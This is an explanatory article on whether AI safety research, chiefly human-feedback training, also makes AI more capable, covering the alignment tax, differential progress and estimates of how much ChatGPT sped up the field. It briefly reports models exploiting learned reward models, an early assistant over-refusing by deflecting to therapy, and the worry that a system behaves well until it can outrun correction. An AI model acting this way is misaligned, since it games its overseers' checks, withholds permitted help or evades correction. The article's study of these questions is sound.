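# Whether AI safety research also makes AI more capable

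## What it means for safety and capability research to be complementary

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce answers that people prefer. AI safety researchers developed it to give machines goals that are hard to write down as a formula, and companies later used it to turn language models into commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT.

*Safety research* aims to lower the risk of harm from AI systems. It includes *alignment*, the attempt to make a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, along with monitoring, robustness and evaluation. *Capability research* aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. Both are defined by their aims, but their effects can differ. When safety research raises general capability as a side effect, the gain is a *capability spillover*, which some of the literature calls a "capabilities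 externality". The size of these spillovers bears on whether governments, companies and donors should fund more safety research, less of it, or a different kind.

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, which developers build in two stages. The first stage produces a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text. The second stage, *post-training*, is all the training that follows, on instructions, preferences and rewards. Researchers compare models using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

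### Why the border is disputed

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, divide safety research into four areas: robustness against attacks and unusual situations, monitoring for hazards, alignment, and "systemic safety", which covers risks from the wider setting in which people use AI. Particular goals can be hard to place in this scheme. Many researchers count truthfulness as a safety goal, but Hendrycks and Mazeika break it into accuracy, calibration (being right 80 percent of the time when claiming 80 percent confidence) and honesty. Getting more facts right makes a model more capable, but a model could become more honest about its ignorance without learning anything new. Similarly, they argue that users prefer smarter models, so training a model on what users like in summaries or computer code partly trains it to be smarter.

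An early alignment project at the AI company Anthropic faced the same difficulty. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) define an aligned system as helpful, honest and harmless, but helpfulness is also what customers pay for. The team wrote about two hundred test comparisons for these qualities, and larger models scored somewhat better on them even before anyone had tried to align the models. The team acknowledged that it had not tried to separate alignment from capability. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of safety benchmarks, reports that many safety scores track general capability so closely that a developer could train a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. It is also hard to guess in advance which benchmarks have this flaw.

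Part of the dispute is about which harms matter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, defines a system as misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. It treats mistakes separately, such as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Its remedies for mistakes include making the AI more capable. Greater capability is therefore a safety measure against accidents, but it does little to address worries about deception. "Alignment" itself also has no single meaning. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three concepts of alignment and argues that a realistic intervention can serve one while working against another.

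Measuring a piece of work's effects on safety and capability separately is more useful than relying on a definition. No definition will settle every borderline case, since a safety team and a product team may want the same method for different reasons.

### Three claims

"Safety research makes AI more capable" can mean at least three things.

Safety and capability research can be complementary in the sense that a safety method makes a given model more useful. This sense is the easiest to test, because an experimenter can apply the method to one of two copies of a model, then compare the copies' benchmark scores or ask users which they prefer.

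Safety and capability research can be complementary in the sense that a safety finding helps other people build stronger models. The evidence for this is what later developers adopted, and why. Askell and colleagues compared how several training methods improve as models grow, and acknowledged that such information "may also be useful for improving AI capabilities, without regard for safety".

It can also mean that safer systems attract money and reach the market sooner. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an undated guide for machine-learning researchers, lists product launches among the things that alignment work makes possible. A company that can stop its chatbot from insulting customers can sell it earlier than a rival that cannot, even if the two models are equally capable.

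One of these claims can be true when the others are false. A filter that blocks dangerous requests may allow a company to launch a model without making the model better at anything. A discovery about the inner workings of neural networks may help a competitor's engineers without changing the model under study. A method may greatly improve a product without speeding up the field, if every competitor was about to find something as good. Showing that a piece of work sped up AI as a whole requires an estimate of its *counterfactual speed-up*, which is how much earlier something happened than it would have without that work.

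### Complements in the economist's sense

In economics, two activities are complements when more of one raises the return on the other. Suppose a better base model would add $10 million to a company's revenue if the company had no way of making the model follow instructions, and $30 million if it had one. The better model and the instruction-following method are then complements, and a company that already owns the method has a stronger reason to pay for the model. In symbols, let V(s, c) be the value that comes from s units of safety work and c units of capability work. The two are complements when

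∂²V / ∂s ∂c > 0.

For any smooth V, the order of differentiation makes no difference, so if the method raises the return on the better model, the better model also raises the return on the method.

That symmetry holds for a single output, such as revenue. Safety and capability are two different outputs, so it takes separate evidence to show that safety work speeds up capability research and that stronger models speed up safety research. There are reasons to expect that stronger models help safety research. Shah and colleagues argue that monitoring should improve as AI does, because AI systems can review other systems' behavior at a scale that human reviewers cannot match. They also propose having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers for a human judge, which depends on models being good at finding flaws. Hendrycks and Mazeika give examples from existing practice. Pretraining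 makes models more accurate, more robust and easier to monitor. More accurate image-recognition models also tend to be better at detecting anomalous inputs, although some methods improved anomaly detection with little change in accuracy.

### The alignment tax

Developers can also lose performance, money or time by making a system aligned. This loss is the *alignment tax*, which papers on reasoning models often call the "safety tax". The tax is negative when alignment improves performance.

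Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, separated three such taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A *development tax* is the cost of the researchers' time, computing and human feedback needed to align the model. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the time it takes to get from a pretrained model to one aligned enough to release. Leike guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, cost roughly 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3 and later fell to about three because the team could reuse data and code.

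Leike also proposed a way of putting a price on lost performance, which is to ask how much extra computing the aligned model needs to catch up. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing and the tax is 100 percent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it writes 1.3 answers per task on average, a tax of 30 percent. (Leike's post gives 40 percent for this case, which counts all four answers as extra.)

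Askell and colleagues measured how a very light form of alignment affects performance. They placed a prompt of 14 invented conversations, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate, before each task, and tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). On two benchmarks that ask for short computer programs, the prompt made small models significantly worse and the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it made models of every size slightly worse, although changes in the test's formatting mattered far more. A prompt leaves the model unaltered, so the result is weak evidence about heavier methods, as the team cautioned. However, a follow-up, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), reported that large models with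 RLHF beat plain language models on nearly all capability tests.

The size of the tax affects whether anyone uses the method. Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch. A much higher tax is tolerable when an AI system does alignment research instead of serving customers. If that research would cost 1 percent as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000 percent raises that only to about 11 percent. According to the reference entry *alignment tax*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between finding ways to get developers to pay the tax and reducing it. Reducing it makes developers more willing to adopt safety methods, and can also bring a product to market sooner.

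### Differential progress and the safety margin

Whether such a trade is worth making depends on timing. The standard framework comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that the world probably cannot prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can affect how fast and in what order different technologies arrive. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, for instance by developing vaccines before biological weapons. This is generally called *differential progress*. In Bostrom's terms, an advance that helps offense and defense equally is neutral for security.

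Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a proposal for research funding and regulation. They modeled it on climate policy, in which governments sped up the development of low-emission technologies. They distinguish substitutes, which offer similar benefits at less risk, from defensive technologies, which protect people without altering the dangerous technology, and from safety technologies, which modify the dangerous technology itself. Alignment methods are safety technologies because they become part of the AI system. This helps explain why spillover is a bigger problem for AI than for vaccination, since a vaccine does not improve the virus. The strategy also requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives, and Sandbrink and colleagues conclude only that both are sometimes possible.

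A simple accounting rule makes the trade explicit. Let S be the date on which adequate safety methods are ready and D the date on which dangerous systems arrive. The safety margin is D − S, and a positive margin means that the methods are ready first. Suppose a project brings S forward by a and D forward by b. The new margin is

(D − b) − (S − a) = (D − S) + (a − b),

so the project changes the margin by a minus b. Bostrom's neutral case is a = b.

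A hypothetical tool for detecting deception in AI systems might bring safety methods forward by 13 weeks and dangerous systems by one week, which would widen the margin by 12 weeks. A hypothetical training method might make chatbots better behaved but also much better at long tasks, bringing safety methods forward by two weeks and dangerous systems by six. It would narrow the margin by four weeks, even though it is a real contribution to safety.

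The figure for b must be a counterfactual speed-up, so it is smaller if others would soon have made the same discovery. Suppose the training method saves capability researchers one week of work in every 25, and that without it dangerous systems would arrive 150 weeks after its publication. If nobody else would have found the method, it saves six weeks. If another laboratory would have found it 25 weeks later, the project is responsible only for the one week saved before then. In that case b is one week, and the project widens the margin by a week instead of narrowing it by four. The table counts weeks from an arbitrary start, with publication in week 50.

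| | Safety methods ready | Dangerous systems arrive | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | week 208 | week 200 | −8 weeks |
| Deception detector | week 195 | week 199 | +4 weeks |
| Training method, nobody else finds it | week 206 | week 194 | −12 weeks |
| Training method, a rival finds it 25 weeks later | week 206 | week 199 | −7 weeks |

The same discount applies to a, because other safety researchers might also have had the idea. The discount is probably larger for b, because far more people work on capability and someone else would probably soon make any commercially valuable discovery. But if a finding comes from an unusual line of safety research, nobody else may have been close to making it, in which case b should be discounted very little.

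The rule also assumes that an earlier D is bad. In 2002, Bostrom himself thought it was desirable to get superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers, such as nanotechnology. The value of an early S also depends partly on the alignment tax, because a finished method does nothing for safety if developers decline to use it.

The largest complication comes from complementarity itself. If stronger models make safety research more productive, then bringing them forward also brings safety methods forward. Let k be the share of the capability speed-up that passes through to safety research in this way. The margin then changes by

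a − (1 − k)b.

If none of it passes through, the training method with a = 2 and b = 6 reduces the margin by four weeks, as before. If half passes through, the margin shrinks by one week, and if two thirds passes through, the margin doesn't change.

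## Human feedback training and how much more useful it made language models

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so someone must first specify what earns a reward. This is easy for a video game with a score but hard for scrambling an egg, where a simple formula will often reward something other than what the cook wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) proposed having the system learn the reward from people's judgments, an approach now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On its first page, the paper gives both a safety reason and a capability reason for this work. It links the difficulty of specifying rewards to concerns about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems, and it says that solving the problem would "greatly expand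 the possible impact of deep RL".

In their experiments, contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the clip that better fitted a short description of the task. Each choice took three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict the choices, and the system trained to maximize the predicted reward. Meanwhile, the contractors continued to compare newer clips, which kept the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Between 15 minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the standard tasks. About an hour was enough to teach behaviors such as a backflip, which it is unclear how anyone would define with a formula. On some tasks, human feedback worked better than the true score, perhaps because people gave credit for partial progress.

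### From comparisons to a trained model

Researchers at OpenAI then used the method to train language models to summarize text, and by 2022 to follow instructions in general. A base model continues the text of a prompt, which often isn't what the user wants. When researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. InstructGPT, the version trained with human feedback, started writing the story.

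In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they made InstructGPT. Paid labelers first supplied examples of good answers for about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For another 33,000 prompts, labelers then ranked between four and nine model-written answers, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

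The comparisons served to train a *reward model*, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. Write r_w for the score of the answer the labeler preferred and r_l for the score of the other one. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into the probability that the labeler prefers the first answer. Chess rating systems similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate who will win.

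Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the labeler prefers A is σ(0.8), or about 69 percent. If the labeler does prefer A, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the labeler prefers B, which had a predicted probability of only 31 percent, the loss is about 1.17. Training then raises B's score and lowers A's, with a larger adjustment than if the prediction had been right. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same losses. For a full ranking, the team averaged the loss over all the pairs.

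In the last step, the language model writes answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. No human rates these answers. The reward model is only an approximation of the labelers, however, and a language model that trains against it for long enough will find answers that score well and read badly. To limit this, the team subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that had learned from the demonstrations:

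reward = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y | x) the probability that the model in training writes that answer, and π₀(y | x) the probability that the starting model writes it. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β at 0.1, an answer that scores 2.0 and has become 20 times more likely than at the start gets a reward of 2.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.7. An odder answer that scores 2.5 but has become 10,000 times more likely gets only about 1.6.

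### What labelers preferred, and what the model lost

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to label data through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, screening them for their ability to recognize harmful text and sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Two labelers agreed on the better answer about 73 percent of the time. During training, the labelers put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

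In the best-known result, labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. That fell to 71 percent in a fairer comparison, where GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions being followed. The test prompts came from customers who were already using InstructGPT models, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3. They were also similar with a separate group of labelers who had produced none of the training data.

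These judgments are about answers to customers' requests and do not mean that the small model knew more than one over a hundred times its size. The comparison shows how little of GPT-3's knowledge reached a user who simply asked for something. Training GPT-3 on other people's instruction data helped less. When the team trained it on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions attached, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78 and 79 percent of the time, respectively. The public collections leaned towards tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification, whereas about 57 percent of customers' requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

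The effects on safety were more mixed. On tasks that required answering only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but this advantage disappeared without that request, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when researchers asked for toxic text. The training had made the model do what people asked, so whether it was safer depended on their requests. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 by the team's measures.

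In its first form, InstructGPT's training also lowered the model's scores on some benchmarks, a loss known as an alignment tax. Scores fell on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and on translation from French to English. Labelers still preferred the model, so it had become more useful to customers even though it scored lower on these benchmarks.

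To reduce the losses, the team paired each update towards higher reward with one towards better prediction of ordinary text from the original pretraining data. This shrank the losses on all the affected tests and lifted the model above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it still trailed on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Labelers liked the answers about as much as before. Raising the drift penalty worked less well because it sharply reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

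Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, about 1.6 percent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations a second. These figures leave out the labelers' pay and the researchers' time. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

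### The tax fell as models grew

A few weeks later, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which covered a much wider range of model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between two answers at every turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In others they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful answer, so that the reward model could learn what to penalize.

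The team averaged accuracy over seven standard tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. Small models became much less accurate after RLHF. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on every test except a trivia test when they had to answer without examples, and did about as well as before when the prompt included some. This trend calls for caution because the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better, and because the team listed the answer choices in the multiple-choice prompts, a format that tends to help large models and hurt small ones.

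Computer programming followed the same pattern. The team took models already trained on Python code and gave them RLHF on ordinary conversations, with hardly any code in the feedback. Small models got worse at writing programs and large ones improved. The improvement was modest, and adding a couple of worked examples to the prompt of the model without RLHF helped slightly more.

Within the safety training itself, helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on harmlessness comparisons did worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer. Early versions of the assistant recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, because refusing or deflecting is easy to learn and scores well on harmful requests. The conflict was also less severe in large models. When the team gave harmlessness ten times the weight in training, the smallest reward model lost 7.4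 percent of its accuracy on helpfulness and the largest only 1.5 percent. This is direct evidence for one half of the complementarity claim, that stronger base models make alignment methods work better.

### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes the comparison on a much stronger model. It gives multiple-choice scores on 28 exams for the base model and for the same model after RLHF. The average score was 73.7 percent before RLHF and 74.0 percent after. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. The table shows the two exams with the most questions and the two with the largest changes.

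| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| Advanced Sommelier | 385 | 74.8% | 77.1% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Average of all 28 exams | | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The large score changes came on short exams, and the drop in microeconomics amounts to four questions. OpenAI concluded that RLHF had not substantially altered what the base model could do. However, each prompt contained worked examples, which helped the base model by showing it how to answer. OpenAI also left out essays and other written answers, where users would notice the difference most, because its way of collecting them probably favored a model that follows instructions.

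GPT-4's post-training improved one part of truthfulness, as Hendrycks and Mazeika break it down, and worsened another. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to draw out common falsehoods, the base model did only slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and RLHF then improved the score a lot. (OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data contained any of the test's questions.) Calibration got worse. The base model's confidence in an answer had closely matched its chance of being right, but after post-training it no longer did.

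### Written principles and automatic checks

Human comparisons are slow to collect and don't record the reasons for labelers' choices. Researchers soon began to replace some of them with written rules. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained a model to be helpful with human feedback, but used a short list of principles instead of human labels for harmfulness. The model criticized and rewrote its own answers using the principles. A model then judged which of two answers fit the principles better, and these judgments replaced the crowdworkers' choices in training the reward model, with the rest of the procedure the same as in RLHF.

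GPT-4's training also used written rules. OpenAI gave copies of GPT-4 a rubric and had them sort the answers of the model being trained into categories, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or a safe answer. These classifications determined an extra reward, which was positive when the model refused a request for illicit advice or answered a harmless question. This let the company correct both excessive caution and excessive compliance. Developers have since written longer documents, often called model specifications, that set out how a model should behave. Someone still has to turn such a document into training examples or rewards, and a model that judges answers by written rules can do part of that work.

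Much of the training for reasoning now uses *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on code. This method needs no learned model of human preferences. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes it as a central component of post-training for mathematics, coding and other reasoning-heavy tasks. Human preferences are still used as well. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) lists imitation of examples, training on preferences and RLHF as the common ways of shaping a model after pretraining. A program can't check whether an apology sounds sincere or whether a summary leaves out what the reader needed, so such qualities still require a human or artificial judge.

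It is harder to say how much of post-training now goes to preference training. Already in 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training method and how its dataset was built, citing competition and safety. It seems clear that preference training was the main step between a base model and a product in 2022, and is now one of several. The gains in usefulness that Ouyang and colleagues measured are therefore poor evidence of how much another improvement in preference training would add today, when every serious competitor's model already follows instructions.

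### Drawing out ability or adding it

After pretraining, a model can become more reliable at something it could already do occasionally, or it can learn something that was out of its reach. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* calls the first *capability elicitation* and the second *capability creation*, and argues that the type of algorithm does not determine which one occurs. Reinforcement learning, for example, can just make existing behavior more likely. More useful questions are what information the training signal carries, where the candidate answers come from, and whether training widens the range of behavior the model can reach.

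The simplest explanation for most of the evidence on RLHF from 2022 and 2023 is elicitation, meaning that pretraining had supplied the skills and RLHF taught the model to use them on request. RLHF's advantage tended to shrink when researchers put examples in the prompt. GPT-3 then lost to InstructGPT less often, Anthropic's large models showed no gain from RLHF on standard tests, and GPT-4's average exam score hardly changed. InstructGPT could also answer questions about code and follow instructions in languages other than English, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could do these things too, but it needed more careful prompting.

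In one apparent exception, Bai and colleagues let their largest coding models make up to 100 attempts at each problem, and the RLHF model still outperformed the base model, even though that many attempts gives a base model many chances to find a rare correct solution. But the base model had slightly outperformed the RLHF model at programming when its prompt included worked examples, so it probably already had the ability. The team called the distinction between adding new abilities and concentrating existing behavior subtle and "perhaps ill-defined", but tentatively suggested a way to measure it. For much of training, reward rose in proportion to the square root of a standard measure of drift from the starting model, and the improvements in that range might only concentrate existing behavior.

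Results are less clear for newer methods. *Primitives and Paths* reports mixed evidence for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In one set of 2025 experiments, researchers made sure that a base model had the separate skills a task required but had never seen them combined. Reinforcement learning taught it to combine them, and the new combinations carried over to other tasks. *Primitives and Paths* concludes that the effect depends on what the base model could already do. Findings about preference training on GPT-3 or GPT-4 therefore can't establish what happens in later models with different training.

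Elicitation adds nothing that a patient user could not already have obtained, but it makes a model more reliable, which has large effects on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete 20 steps in a row about 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will finish about 82 percent of the time. Elicitation can therefore turn a model that usually fails at a job into one that usually completes it. This includes harmful jobs, unless the training also teaches the model to refuse them.

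Elicitation also makes safety and capability research complements, meaning that progress in one makes progress in the other more valuable. If a model's usefulness is e × c, where c is what the base model can do with ideal prompting and e is the share of that an ordinary user obtains, then raising c from 50 to 70 adds 8 points when e is 0.4 and 16 points when RLHF has raised e to 0.8. If RLHF instead added a fixed amount of new ability to any model, improving the base model would add the same usefulness with or without RLHF. The formula is a simplification, but Bai and colleagues found that larger models benefited more from RLHF, which fits the first case better.

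A safety method can therefore give a developer a stronger reason to build a bigger model even if it leaves the current model's underlying abilities unchanged. Following Ouyang and colleagues' advice to spend on alignment before size would leave less money for bigger models in the short run. That constraint loosens when a more useful product brings in new money, as happened after the release of ChatGPT.

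## Whether human feedback training sped up the field

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by January it had 100 million users on some estimates, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so some people who worried about AI risk blamed alignment research for setting off a commercial race. Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, defended the research against this charge in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). In the comments, he and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, tried to estimate ChatGPT's effect in dollars and weeks.

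### Why Christiano worked on it

Since 2015, Christiano had thought that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do damage faster than anyone could correct it. The remedies he had in mind, such as giving the judges AI assistants, also required learning from expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought this kind of learning was impractical for more mundane reasons. He worked on RLHF to show that it was practical and to get people working on the harder problems.

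He argues that a field makes progress by solving real problems one at a time. Few researchers will care that RLHF might fail in some speculative way if nobody has built it or seen the failure. Building it also shows which older ideas are unnecessary, since some were needed only if learning from human feedback took far too much data. More ambitious proposals use the same parts. In debate, for example, AI systems argue in front of a human judge, whose verdict becomes the reward.

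Christiano conceded in the comments that this benefit arrived later than he had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small language models, but they needed models about 100 times larger than he expected. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that work at a smaller scale. He found this the most compelling argument that his work had not had much impact.

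He expects any speed-up from safety research to be small in general, because safety researchers are a small share of the field, aren't trying to accelerate it, and work alongside so many others that each additional person adds less. In early 2023 he also thought that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits, since training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but he thought that would also make it more certain that someone else would develop it.

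Christiano added a footnote to the post after readers, including the physicist Michael Nielsen, drew very different conclusions from it. In the footnote, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top ten. He guessed that this work sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

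One commenter objected to this defense, arguing that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did neither harm nor good, and if they wouldn't have, he was responsible for the acceleration. Christiano replied that most research matters by making things happen sooner or differently, so both the benefits and the harms of having RLHF early have to be estimated. The safety-margin rule is based on the same comparison.

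Christiano also doubted that a delay would have helped much. In his view, without RLHF people would have underestimated language models for longer, and investment would later have grown faster from a lower level. He thinks most useful safety work will happen on systems close to being dangerous, so he expected the faster growth to cancel most of the benefit of a delay. The delay would have helped more if governments or companies had used the extra time to agree on a slowdown.

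### Ten billion dollars

Habryka argued that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and that this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research (separate from the $10 billion deal between Microsoft and OpenAI that MIT Technology Review mentions). He also doubted that anyone else had been close. He said that GPT-3 had been out for a year and a half (actually almost two and a half years, which helps his argument), and that the only other company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

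The claim about GPT-3 is too strong. OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a newer base model also trained on billions of lines of code, and Christiano pointed out that GPT-3.5 was significantly more capable than GPT-3.

His first objection to the $10 billion was that one could make similar claims for GPT-3, Google's leadership, the transformer architecture and much else, and that these would add up to more than all the variation in AI investment. He later withdrew part of this objection, because the variances of independent causes add up, not their standard deviations. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

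Habryka then explained his $10 billion figure. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, including money that companies such as Google and Microsoft spent internally. He guessed that this could vary by about 50 percent between years, and that half the variation depended on how well products did. Product performance would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is 8 to 20 percent of that. He thought this share was reasonable for by far the biggest AI product in years.

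Christiano had been using a much narrower definition of AI investment than Habryka, but he was happy to accept that $10 billion is an increase of 2 to 5 percent on Habryka's definition. He guessed that such an increase would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

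He didn't show how he converted percentages to weeks, but a simple model gives similar results. Suppose AI investment doubles every year and progress depends only on investment. Raising investment permanently by a fraction x then brings progress forward by log₂(1 + x) years, which is 1.5 weeks for 2 percent and 3.7 weeks for 5 percent. Progress also depends on things money can't quickly buy, such as experienced researchers, so a somewhat lower estimate makes sense. If the increase lasts only one year, it pays for 1 to 2.6 weeks of work at that year's rate of spending, but less than a week once annual spending has quadrupled.

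Another commenter thought Habryka's total was much too high, because a company that invested $50 billion in a year would have to hire about 55,000 people if each cost $300,000 in salary and twice that in equipment. He suggested $50 billion for all the major companies together. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups and other new organizations gives a total of $150 billion, of which $10 billion is about 7 percent. The smaller total makes ChatGPT's share larger, which would raise Christiano's estimate to about three weeks.

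Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending and so had three to five times the effect per dollar. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from further investment that the first $10 billion might attract, and from a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He also worried that more companies would now compete and that regulation would become harder. When he saw the report of 100 million users, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50 percent.

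| What the estimate covers | Whose estimate | AGI arrives earlier by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | Christiano | a few days |
| $10 billion more investment, for one year | Christiano | less than a week |
| $10 billion more investment, lasting | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

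None of these estimates is for RLHF itself. Habryka credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would mean it sped up the field by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, in which case RLHF accounts for little of the one to four weeks he attributed to ChatGPT. Their estimates for ChatGPT are fairly close, but they disagree about whether another method could have had the same effect.

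### Whether imitation would have been enough

The most direct evidence comes from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which share the same base model. OpenAI trained the first to imitate human-written answers and model-written answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. It trained the second with a reward model and reinforcement learning, and released it two days before ChatGPT.

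*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, with the earlier model on 21 datasets. The RLHF model was about as good on most tasks and worse on some, including judging whether a film review was positive. In a test of identifying opinions about particular features in laptop reviews, with no examples in the prompt, the earlier model scored 86.4 percent and the RLHF model 83.8 percent. With three examples, the scores were 85.4 and 85.9 percent. The version of ChatGPT's model that OpenAI sold to developers also performed about as well as text-davinci-003.

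The two models differed more in their answers to open-ended requests. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared them on 250 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. With four examples in the prompt, the RLHF model classified 87.2 percent correctly and the older model 91.6 percent, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, the RLHF model's accuracy was more than 30 percent higher than the older model's. It could also write a rhyming poem on request, which the older model mostly couldn't, and its one-sentence summaries averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for the older model. Scale AI supplied OpenAI with the human feedback for the RLHF model, so the company had an interest in a good result. Still, the results fit the earlier evidence that RLHF mostly makes existing abilities easier to use.

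This supports Christiano's view that the difference was real but modest. However, the comparison has two weaknesses as a test of what would have happened without research on human feedback. OpenAI's documentation warned that models trained by the same method might have used different data, so RLHF may not be the only difference. The older model had also learned from human ratings, so without that research OpenAI might have had neither model.

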